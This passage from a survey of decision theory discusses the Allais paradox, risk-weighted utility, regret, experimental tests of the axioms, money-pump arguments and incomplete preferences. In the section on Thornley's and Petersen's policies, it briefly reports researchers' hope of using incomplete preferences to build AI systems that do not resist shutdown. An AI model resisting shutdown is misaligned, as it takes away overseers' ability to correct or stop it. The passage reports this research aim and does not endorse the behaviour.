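The risk-weighted values give the Allais pattern, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the near-certain gamble and the 10% long shot. In both choices, the riskier option's chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million adds 0.10² × 1 = 0.01 to its value, but the option also lowers the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point. Going from 100% to 99% subtracts 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, which is more than the gain, while going from 11% to 10% subtracts only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021.

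Buchak's theory also lets us describe Dev, who values every dollar equally but hates to gamble. If his risk function is p², an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth ¼ × $100 = $25 to him, as we supposed. Cara may instead maximise expected utility, with utility equal to the square root of her winnings, so the same gamble is also worth $25 to her. But they would value an even chance of $100 or $25 differently. It is worth $56.25 to Cara, because her average utility is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, and 7.5² = 56.25. It is worth only 25 + ¼ × 75 = $43.75 to Dev. Expected-utility theory would have to attribute all of Dev's caution to the shape of his utility curve.

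That explanation has odd consequences for small gambles. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Refusing the small gamble implies that an extra dollar is worth at least one-eleventh less to her each time her wealth rises by $210. These reductions compound, so even unlimited winnings would add only a limited amount of utility. Dev would refuse the small gamble too, but he would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum over $3,000.

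Buchak keeps a weaker form of independence. In her theory, replacing a result that two acts share doesn't change how the acts rank, as long as the events stay in the same order from worst to best. In Allais's case the order changes, because ticket 1 is worse than tickets 12 to 100 in the near-certain gamble but better than them in the 11% long shot. Machina's 1982 approach instead requires only that preferences change smoothly with the probabilities. An agent then evaluates small changes as an expected-utility maximiser would, but with utilities that can differ from one lottery to another.

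Thoma and Weisberg objected in 2017 that Buchak's theory may not explain the Allais pattern, because the prizes aren't final outcomes. Even a person with a certain million doesn't know how the rest of her life will go. Suppose there is an even chance that good luck elsewhere in her life will add 1 to her utility, whatever she wins. The certain million then has a risk-weighted value of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. With the near-certain gamble, her chances of reaching utilities of at least 1, 2 and 3 are 0.995, 0.545 and 0.05. The squares of these chances add up to about 1.29, which is more than 1.25, so she should now take the gamble. She should still choose the 10% long shot, so her choices no longer fit the Allais pattern.

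A supporter of Buchak could answer that people choose between the prizes without considering the other risks in their lives. This may be true, but it only describes how people simplify the decision. If the theory is meant to show that the Allais pattern is rational, we also need a reason why they should simplify it that way.

### Does regret make the outcomes different?

Some defenders of expected utility accept the Allais pattern but deny that it violates the axioms. Someone who draws ticket 1 gets nothing with either the near-certain gamble or the 10% long shot, but only the near-certain gamble leaves her knowing that she gave up a certain million. If she cares about regret, these are two different outcomes, because an outcome must include everything the agent cares about. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the pattern no longer contradicts the axioms.

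If the utilities are still 0, 1 and 2, and x is the utility of getting nothing and regretting it, the near-certain gamble has an expected utility of 1.09 + 0.01x. This is less than 1 only if x is below −9, so the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as losing a million dollars. If $5 million had a utility of 1.11 instead of 2, x would only have to be below −0.1. Regret is therefore a plausible explanation of these choices for people who think $5 million is only slightly better than $1 million, but not for everyone who makes them.

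Some people might make the same choices even when they couldn't feel regret. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a similar choice near the end of your life, where the draw will take place after your death and your children will receive the money without ever hearing about the lottery. You might still prefer the certain sum. The textbook therefore suggests including in the outcome the fact that you took an avoidable risk, which is true whether or not anyone feels bad about it. In 2017 Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson proposed a theory in which the desirability of what happens can depend on what would have happened otherwise. Getting nothing can then be worse if a different choice would have guaranteed you something.

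Redescription seems especially natural when people care about fairness. In an example that the textbook takes from Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child directly. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", she violates independence, because the expected utility of the toss can't be higher than the utilities of both outcomes. But she isn't irrational. She cares about how the treat is allocated, so "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother chose him".

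It is hard to know how much detail to allow. If we may add any detail we like, the axioms rule out nothing, as Hodgson complained. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts this but replies that the theory is still testable when we have independent evidence about what people want. For example, we can safely assume that players in the world chess championship want to win. This is a good reply if we are using the theory to predict behaviour. But if we are using it as a norm, it should identify mistakes, and it can't do so if any apparent mistake could be evidence of an unusual desire.

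The same problem arises for transitivity. Broome's example in *Weighing Goods* is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to form a cycle. But Maurice may say that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, and merely restful if he could have gone to Rome. If so, staying at home is two different outcomes, and there is no cycle.

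Broome would make the axioms restrict preferences again by counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps a person can reasonably care about having acted like a coward, but she can't reasonably care whether an option was printed on the left or the right of the page, so on Broome's view she can't use that difference to explain away a violation.

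But Broome's rule limits what an agent may prefer, as well as how her preferences may fit together. Under the rule, two preferences that would be consistent if every difference between outcomes counted can be inconsistent because the agent cares about a difference she has no reason to care about. People who like expected-utility theory for its neutrality about what to want must give up some of that neutrality to accept the rule.

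The rule also makes whether the choices in Allais's case violate independence depend on whether someone may reasonably care that she gave up a certain million. If she may, the two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes and her choices satisfy independence; otherwise they are the same outcome and her choices violate it. We have to decide whether it is reasonable to care about certainty before we can apply the axiom, so we can't use the axiom to decide that.

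Redescribing outcomes also makes utility harder to measure, because the measurement relies on lotteries over the outcomes. Suppose the mother's outcomes include "Abbie gets the treat, and chance played no part" and "Ben gets the treat, and chance played no part". A lottery between them would have to use chance to produce an outcome in which chance played no part, which is impossible. Similarly, nobody can offer a lottery in which the agent regrets giving up a certain million that was never available. Completeness requires the agent to rank these impossible lotteries, and it is hard to see why a rational agent should rank them.

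One solution is to stop using lotteries. In the 1960s, Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey constructed utilities from preferences among propositions. Instead of a lottery over two outcomes, the agent considers the proposition that one or the other occurs, which is possible if either outcome is. Outcomes can then include regret or fairness, and we can still derive utilities from preferences, but these preferences are even further from any choice the agent could make.

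### Do people regard their violations as mistakes?

Experiments can show whether people choose as Allais predicted, and whether they still want to after thinking about it. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people about hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. Offered either 2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% chose the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options. Now 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Most respondents (61%) made both popular choices and so violated independence.

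The pattern is less reliable than this result suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It was more likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize was close to the top one. In some designs, people were more likely to violate independence in the opposite direction. Theories built to explain the Allais pattern don't predict this reversal.

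Paul Slovic and Tversky investigated whether people consider their violations mistakes in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. The Allais pattern remained the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that recent experiments with real payments have confirmed the result.

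Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before showing them any lotteries. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw pictures in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. Each picture illustrated a rule, such as independence, and subjects decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. They then chose among actual lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. The experimenters paid each subject according to one randomly selected decision, so any of these decisions could affect the payment.

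In the abstract, 83% of the subjects selected independence, while only 14% selected an absurd rule that reversed its recommendation. But 75% of those who selected independence then violated it. The table shows how they dealt with the 96 resulting conflicts, and how subjects dealt with all 468 conflicts across the study's six axioms.

| Response to the conflict | Independence | All six axioms |
|---|---|---|
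| Changed the lottery choices to fit the axiom | 34% | 47% |
| Dropped the axiom | 16% | 13% |
| Left the conflict alone | 47% | 37% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 3% |

When people resolved a conflict over independence, they sided with the axiom about twice as often as with their choices. This gives some support to Savage, who had also changed his mind in favour of the axiom. But the most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that this may be partly because subjects were tired, since they left more conflicts unresolved towards the end of the experiment. It may also be harder to see why a choice violates an axiom about mixtures.

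A follow-up with 500 people online gives us more reason for caution. Of these, 75% selected independence and 25% selected its absurd opposite. Subjects who violated independence changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped it in 24%. For the absurd rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. The online subjects were probably less attentive, but these results suggest that some people revise their choices to match a rule because they selected it, rather than because they find it convincing. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence, whereas those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

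Herweg and colleagues thought the original design made the axioms look too attractive. People may be more willing to accept a sensible rule when they compare it with an absurd one, and only those who had selected a rule could revise their choices in light of it. Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, displayed the lotteries so that the reasons for regret were easier to see, and let all their subjects reconsider. They didn't test independence itself, but they did test a close relative called branch independence, which Allais's choices violate. It requires that if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both lotteries doesn't change their ranking.

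Only 40% of the 237 subjects in the main experiment selected branch independence. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the subject corrected it and endorsed the axiom in the end, and as intentional if the subject kept violating the axiom and rejected it in the end. Of the violations of branch independence that fit one of these descriptions, 91% were intentional. Among subjects who had initially selected the axiom, the figure was 62.5%, but there were too few cases to rule out an even split.

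"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Someone who never selected the axiom and then left all her answers unchanged counts as violating it intentionally, whether she had thought carefully about it or just wanted to finish. But the results show that the approval Nielsen and Rehbeck found depends a good deal on how experimenters present the axiom. Herweg and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side, from a 2021 paper by Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball. People in that study saw the same decision as a simple lottery and as a compound one, and on average they revised their choices to agree with independence.

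### What can experiments show about a norm?

None of these results can establish by itself whether rationality requires independence. People can persist in an error without making it correct, as they can in arithmetic. Approval of a general rule is also weak evidence, because people often accept a rule before they have seen a case that makes them doubt it. A subject who drops independence after seeing what it implies about her own choices may be learning something about the axiom, just as Savage thought he had learned something about his choices.

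Małecka describes a dispute among historians about how expected utility became a norm. Some think economists began to treat it mainly as a standard of rational choice only after experiments had shown that it described people's choices badly. Others reply that economists had discussed its normative status almost from the beginning. Małecka argues that the axioms can, at most, make one idea of rationality precise. We would need a further argument to show that people ought to follow the axioms.

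The economist Itzhak Gilboa gives experiments a larger role. In 2010 he proposed asking whether people would want to change their decisions after someone had explained the axioms and their implications. He counts a decision as irrational by a person's own standards if they would want to change it, and otherwise as rational for them, even if it violates an axiom. By this test, Savage's first choice was a mistake and Allais's was not, so independence is a requirement for some people but not others.

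Someone who thinks rationality requires the same of everyone will reject Gilboa's test. But the experiments still matter to her if she defends independence as obvious on reflection, because she then has to explain why some people who have reflected on it, including Allais, don't find it obvious. She could say they have misunderstood the axiom, or look for an argument that doesn't depend on its being obvious.

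## Does an agent lose anything by breaking the axioms?

Defenders of expected utility try to show that an agent who violates an axiom can end up worse off by its own standards. This argument doesn't depend on anyone finding the axioms obvious. They usually use a money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers such an argument for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

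### Paying for what you already have

In Gustafsson's opening example, it is 1955 and a dean has three contracts on his desk.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

A candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because one step in rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more. She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

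She could have avoided this by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and then stop. She can predict that if she ever holds B, she will pay to return to A. Exchanging C for B would therefore leave her with A and $60 less, and she would rather keep C. So she makes the first trade and refuses the second. Reasoning this way, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction.

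Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The candidate again holds A, and she knows that the dean will make these offers in order until she accepts one:

1. She pays $20, keeps A and ends the negotiation.
2. She exchanges A for B.
3. She exchanges A for C.

She could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But she prefers C to A, so she would accept the last offer. So if she refused the second offer, she would end up with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she accepts the first offer and pays the dean $20 for a contract she already had. The same scheme works on preference cycles of any length.

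Each of her choices is sensible given what she expects to do later. Gustafsson blames her preferences, because they mean she can't rely on herself to refuse the later offers. Few people with cyclic preferences will meet such a dean, so he doesn't claim that they will lose money. He assumes instead that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. Someone who thinks preferences need only serve us well in situations we are likely to face can reject this assumption.

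### Allais's choices in two stages

The pump for independence depends on a conflict between what the agent plans and what she later wants. Take someone who makes Allais's choices, so that she prefers the 10% long shot at $5 million to the 11% long shot at $1 million. We can split the long shots into two stages. She first learns whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million unless she holds ticket 1. Suppose that she would take the sure million at that point. Before the draw, someone offers to commit her to the gamble for a fee of $100, which she must pay whether or not she wins. Her decision tree looks like this:

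- Pay $100: she wins $5 million on tickets 2–11 and nothing on the others.
- Refuse to pay:
  - Tickets 12–100 (89%): she wins nothing.
  - Tickets 1–11 (11%): she chooses between
    - $1 million for certain, and
    - the gamble, which pays $5 million on tickets 2–11 and nothing on ticket 1.

Planning to gamble amounts to choosing the 10% long shot, and planning to take the million amounts to choosing the 11% one. Before the draw, she prefers the plan to gamble. Her outcome depends on how she deals with her later change of mind.

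A naive chooser picks the best plan open to her without asking whether she will carry it out. She refuses to pay the fee and plans to gamble, but takes the million if her ticket is one of the first eleven. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would do this, which would leave her with an 11% chance of the million, so she pays the fee. A resolute chooser, as the philosopher Edward McClennen described her in 1990, refuses to pay, plans to gamble, and gambles when the time comes because that was her plan.

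| Chooser | Pays the fee? | Choice on tickets 1–11 | Lottery she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Sure million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | Yes | None, as she is committed to the gamble | 10% chance of $5 million, less $100 |
| Resolute | No | Gamble | 10% chance of $5 million |

The sophisticated chooser pays $100 for a lottery that the resolute chooser gets for free. Gustafsson uses a decision tree of this form to argue that preferences that violate independence are irrational.

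Someone might avoid the loss in this tree by preferring the gamble once she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. But suppose tickets 12–100 now pay $1 million instead of nothing. Before the draw, she prefers the certain million to the near-certain gamble, but she expects to choose the gamble if she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven. She would therefore pay to commit to the million in advance. If she would be indifferent after learning this, a more complicated money pump exploits her Allais choices directly.

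### Hammond's derivation of independence

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from two assumptions about decision trees. Suppose an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q. In the trees Hammond used, she reaches a choice between p and q with probability α and otherwise receives r.

One assumption is that when she reaches the choice, only what she can still get matters. She therefore chooses p, as she would if nothing had come before. The other assumption is that the plan she carries out is the one she would pick if she could choose among the resulting lotteries all at once. Her plans lead to αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. She will carry out the plan that leads to the first, so she must prefer it to the second, as independence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Hammond's wider result as a proof that agents who don't maximise expected utility will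 be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist over time.

McClennen and Machina reject the assumption that an agent's choice should depend only on what she can still get. McClennen's resolute chooser also takes her earlier plan into account, and Machina's agent also considers the risks she has already run. The mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat is an example of the latter. If the coin favours Abbie, the mother won't want to toss it again, because Ben has already had his chance. This is so even though a new toss would give the children exactly the chances she wanted them to have before the first one.

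The example is persuasive, but it may not help with Allais's choices. The fair toss is part of the mother's outcome, so the two situations differ in something she still cares about. It is less clear why a prize that an agent could have won on ticket 50 should matter to her once she knows she holds ticket 5. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that Machina shows only that an option's value can depend on what the agent chose earlier, when he also needed to show that it can depend on what she could have chosen but didn't.

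Gustafsson criticises resolute choice by asking whether the resolute chooser still prefers the sure million when she gambles. If she does, she is choosing against a preference that already takes account of everything she cares about, including any value she places on keeping to plans. If she now prefers the gamble because she planned to take it, she has avoided the money pump by changing her preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with the old ones. She could reply that following the plan serves the preferences she had at the start. Gustafsson answers that those preferences were a good reason to make the plan but are no reason to follow it once she would rather do something else.

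This answer assumes that she should act on her present preferences. In 2020 Thoma pointed out that Hammond's argument also needs a second standard. If we judge an agent by how well she achieves what she wants at each moment, she should take the million when offered it, and we can't fault her if the result differs from her original plan. If we judge her by the options open to her at the start, she should have carried out the plan and gambled. Neither standard supports both of Hammond's assumptions. Gustafsson replies that a rational agent must meet both standards, and that an expected-utility maximiser always can. But someone who accepts only one of the standards has no reason to count failing the other as a loss. The sophisticated chooser, for instance, can say that the free 10% long shot was never really available to her, because she knew she wouldn't gamble.

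### Two careers and a small raise

So far, the agent has always preferred one of her options or been indifferent between them. Suppose that a woman can become a lawyer or a musician. She has thought hard about both careers and prefers neither. Someone then adds $1,000 a year to the lawyer's salary. She would rather be a lawyer with the raise than without it, but she still doesn't prefer law to music. If she had been indifferent between the two careers, even a small raise should have made her prefer law. Completeness rules out this kind of preferential gap, in which an agent neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

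The test matters because she has to choose something. If a preference is just a choice, she satisfies completeness automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But she might pick law on one occasion and music on another, with or without the raise. An observer who repeated the choice and also tried small improvements could therefore distinguish a gap in her preferences from indifference.

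We can't represent her preferences with a single utility function, but we can with a set of them. Each function is one way of completing her preferences, and she prefers one option to another when every function ranks the first higher. Two functions are enough here, and we can add a career in teaching as another option.

| Career | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 |
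| Law with the raise | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Music | 4 | 8 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, but one ranks both law options above music and the other ranks neither above it. If her beliefs are also imprecise, we can pair each utility function with a probability function.

This representation describes her preferences, but we need a further rule to determine what she may choose. If her options are law, music and teaching, no career beats another on both functions, so a rule that excludes only dominated options permits all three. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one function, so it excludes teaching. A more cautious rule, which compares options by their lowest expected utility, selects teaching, because its lowest value is 5, compared with 4 for each of the other careers.

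### Are the gaps real?

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them. Many philosophers also hold that rationality constrains the judgements we make but doesn't require us to judge every pair of options. On their view, someone's incomplete preferences are rational if she could fill in the gaps without breaking the other requirements.

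Completeness is less demanding than it may sound, however. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. An agent can therefore have complete preferences over options it has never considered, just as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it doesn't store. Our would-be lawyer's preferences are incomplete only because she has compared the two careers and still ranks neither at least as high as the other.

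Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further in *The Case for Comparability* (2023). They argue that whenever two things can be compared at all with an expression such as "taller" or "better", one is at least as tall, or at least as good, as the other. Their evidence includes inferences that seem plainly valid. For example, if law is a good career for someone and music isn't, then law seems bound to be the better one. That inference could fail if it were possible for neither career to be at least as good as the other.

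The woman's reaction to the raise then needs another explanation, and vagueness can provide one. It may be unclear whether law is better than music, just as it may be unclear exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and a small raise need not settle the matter. This explanation is good if her preferences are judgements about which career is better. It is weaker if they are only tendencies to choose, because her tendencies can have a gap whether or not the word "better" does.

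Gaps also cause trouble when we add risk. Suppose that she can choose between two tickets whose results depend on a coin toss.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With raises | Law with a raise | Music with a raise |
| Without raises | Music | Law |

However the coin lands, she won't prefer what the ticket with raises gives her to what the other ticket would have given her, so it seems permissible for her not to prefer the ticket with raises. But that ticket gives her an even chance of the same two careers with better pay, so it also seems that she must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, hold that she must. Representing her preferences with a set of utility functions leads to the same conclusion, because the raises increase the ticket's expected utility on both functions. People with complete preferences never face this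 conflict.

On each utility function, an even chance of law or music has expected utility 6, while teaching has utility 5. So she prefers the coin toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither law nor music to teaching. This violates a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance. It requires that if someone prefers one lottery to another, she also prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that in a sufficiently rich range of options, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

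A defender of gaps can accept the coin toss. If she regards the two functions as two reasonable ways of weighing her values, she can prefer the toss because both favour it. But she must then explain why she should toss a coin when she already knows she won't prefer the result to teaching.

### A pump for gaps

The simplest money pump against gaps in preferences has two trades. The woman has a contract with a law firm. An agent offers to exchange it for a contract with an orchestra, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer law to music. He then offers to exchange the orchestra contract for the law contract at $100 less. She may accept again, since the $100 difference isn't enough to make her prefer the orchestra. She would then have the same law job she started with, at $100 less.

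Nothing forces her to accept either trade, so the agent can't count on his profit. Gustafsson also thinks she should refuse the first one. If she accepts it, she might end up with something worse than her original contract, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to it. But he shows that the same caution can be turned against her. Suppose that she knows the agent will make these offers in order until she accepts one:

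1. She keeps the law contract but pays $100.
2. She keeps the law contract but pays $200.
3. She exchanges it for the orchestra contract.
4. She exchanges it for the orchestra contract and pays $100.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law contract at no cost. But at the last offer, she might choose either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the orchestra contract and $100 poorer, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the orchestra contract, so if she is cautious, she accepts it. The second offer is then in effect a choice between paying $200 for the law contract and getting the orchestra contract for free, and she might again choose either way. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $200 instead of $100, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the law contract at a cost of $100. So she accepts the first offer and pays $100 for the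 law contract she already has.

### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) proposes a simple defence. An agent with gaps can always refuse an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. In the two-trade pump, someone following this policy who has given up the law contract for music won't accept the same contract at $100 less.

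The policy also defeats the longer pump. At the fourth offer, the woman has already turned down the orchestra contract for free, so she won't pay $100 for it. At the second offer, she has already turned down the chance to pay $100 for law, so she won't pay $200. She knows that if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with law or music and pay nothing, so the cautious choice is now to refuse.

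Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options and later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A and then chooses between B and C. Because it thought ahead, at least one of these isn't worse than A. The policy could require it to take C when it prefers B only if B were worse than A. But C is worse than B, so C would also be worse than A, which contradicts the fact that at least one of them isn't.

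John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences do end up with options worse than others they could have had. Petersen (2023) responds in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a more general version of the policy. At each point, the agent considers the plans its current preferences permit and picks one that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that a sophisticated chooser who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The result for naive choosers requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Resolute choosers are safe because they never carry out a plan they considered worse at the start.

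Gustafsson has replied that his objection was never about poor memory. He argues that at the second trade, the woman has no reason to rule out law at $100 less, because it is no worse than the orchestra contract, her only remaining alternative. The better offer she once had shouldn't matter to her then, because he considers it a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket that someone has bought and no longer wants to use.

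But people who honour sunk costs usually do something they would rather not do, such as sitting through a bad play. This woman gives up nothing she prefers when she keeps the orchestra contract. She may break a tie however she likes, so she doesn't need a reason to think that law at $100 less is the wrong choice. Gustafsson's own rule of caution applies even if she is certain how she will break the tie, so it can require her to pay $100 to protect herself from a choice she knows she won't make. The money pump gives her little reason to fill the gaps in her preferences if she can reliably follow Thornley's policy.

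The policy has drawbacks. The agent must keep a record of her past options, and two agents with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because of their histories. The policy also needs an exception for unexpected events. Suppose the woman turns down law for music, the orchestra unexpectedly closes, and she must choose between unemployment and law at a lower salary. Both are worse than the offer she turned down, so the policy as stated rules out both. Petersen's version avoids this problem because it only breaks ties among plans that her present preferences permit.

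Another worry is that the agent will end up acting as if it had no gaps. After trading law for music, the woman will refuse law at $100 less every time, just as she would if she preferred music. In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one reader objected that the agent in effect picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The objection matters to researchers who hope to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, because they care about what the system does.

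Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer the hay, and it might walk towards the water next time. He also considers agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, the rule never completes their preferences, and if new ones do appear, the number of options the agent can't compare limits how far the rule can complete them. These results show that the gaps in the agent's preferences remain in what it is permitted to choose. But as the reader said, an observer who sees only a single sequence of choices may see no difference between this agent and one with complete preferences.

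Some arguments for the other axioms also depend on completeness. Thornley points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losing money, and that any money pump that seems to establish an axiom relies on further assumptions. A commenter replied with a small theorem: if an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches that returns it to its starting point makes it pay on balance, then its preferences contain no cycles. But an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the form of independence in Jensen's axioms also require completeness, though his money pumps against strict cycles and for the weakest form of independence do not.

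### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has asked why an agent with cyclic preferences should mind being money-pumped. The dean's candidate ends up with A and $60 less, and she prefers A to that, so by that preference she has lost out. But she also prefers C with $20 less to A, B with $40 less to C with $20 less, and A with $60 less to B with $40 less, so by those preferences every trade made her better off. Why should she change her preferences because of the first one, rather than keep them because of the other three?

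Grace thinks an inconsistency in someone's preferences can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. She would then exchange $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and would be equally willing to make the reverse trades. If she considers a loaf of bread worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples to her. By combining such exchanges, she can trade almost any collection of goods for any other without making a trade she dislikes. Grace compares this to believing a contradiction, from which every conclusion follows. Such a person could judge it better to become less coherent just as well as she could judge it better to become more so.

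Contract A and the same contract with $60 less differ only in money, and the candidate has no reason to want less of it. She could more easily be wrong about her other preferences, because they require her to weigh rank against salary. If she trusts the easy comparison more, she has a reason of her own to revise one of the hard ones. But the pump doesn't determine which one she should revise. She could decide that rank is worth less than she thought, or more, and either change would stop the dean from pumping her for money.

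The woman with the two careers has no such conflict. She never preferred music to her law contract, or law at $100 less to music, so her preferences give her no reason to be glad if she loses the $100. If she does lose it, she can agree that she made a mistake without giving up any of her preferences.

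## Should the theory take preferences as given?

A money pump may give the dean's candidate a reason to revise her preferences, but the axioms require no revision if preferences are already consistent. Economists usually treat an agent's preferences as "given", which means known and fixed before she chooses. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman lists this among several assumptions that economists add to the axioms, often without stating them.

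### Why leave preferences alone?

The philosophical case for taking preferences as given goes back to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought that reason discovers what is true, including which acts lead to which results, but that only desires move us to act. He also thought that a desire can't be false, because it doesn't describe the world. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Reason can still correct a desire that depends on a mistake. If you want to drink from a glass because you think it contains water, you have reason to stop wanting to when you learn that it contains bleach.

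Economists have their own reasons for taking preferences as given. Many see their job as helping people get what they want, and an adviser who replaced her clients' aims with better ones would be imposing her values on them. Holding aims fixed also makes behaviour easier to explain. One example, from an essay in The New York Review of Books, is the question of why Saddam Hussein didn't mine the bridges over the Tigris if he wanted to obstruct an invading army. His inaction is puzzling only if we assume his aims stayed the same.

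The assumption also keeps the theory testable. Someone who chooses x over y today and y over x tomorrow may be inconsistent, or her tastes may have changed. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that the passage of time makes it hard to tell which. If economists could always attribute such reversals to a change of taste, the reversals would never count as evidence against the theory.

None of these reasons implies that people ought to keep their current preferences. Hausman thinks that deliberating over one's preferences or changing them is not irrational. On his account, economists assume fixed preferences to separate the questions they want to study from other questions about decisions.

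### Can fixed tastes explain changed behaviour?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. On their view, an economist should keep looking for differences in prices or incomes to explain behaviour, including unrecorded prices. They were rejecting the traditional view that tastes are "the unchallengeable axioms of a man's behavior". On the traditional view, we may punish a taste for arson but can't argue an adult out of it, and an economist who traces a change in behaviour to a change in taste has to leave it to psychologists to explain why the taste changed.

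Stigler and Becker illustrated the method with music. The more good music some people hear, the more they want to hear, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker supposed instead that a listener has an unchanging utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she enjoys and Z is everything else. She produces appreciation, which she can't buy, from her time and her skill as a listener. Her skill grows with education and the appreciation she has enjoyed before.

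Suppose an hour of her time is worth $20. At first she needs ten hours of listening for one unit of appreciation, so a unit costs her $200. After some years she needs only five hours, so the cost falls to $100 and she buys more appreciation. If she goes from 4 units a year to 12, her listening time rises from 40 hours to 60, but if she goes only to 6, it falls to 30. She therefore spends more time on music only if her demand responds strongly to the price.

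Early listening is also an investment, because it saves time later. Stigler and Becker write the full cost of a unit of appreciation as w/MP − A, where w is the value of an hour, MP is the appreciation that another hour produces, and A is the value of the time saved in future. For a beginner, w/MP is $20 ÷ 0.1 = $200, and subtracting A makes the full cost somewhat lower.

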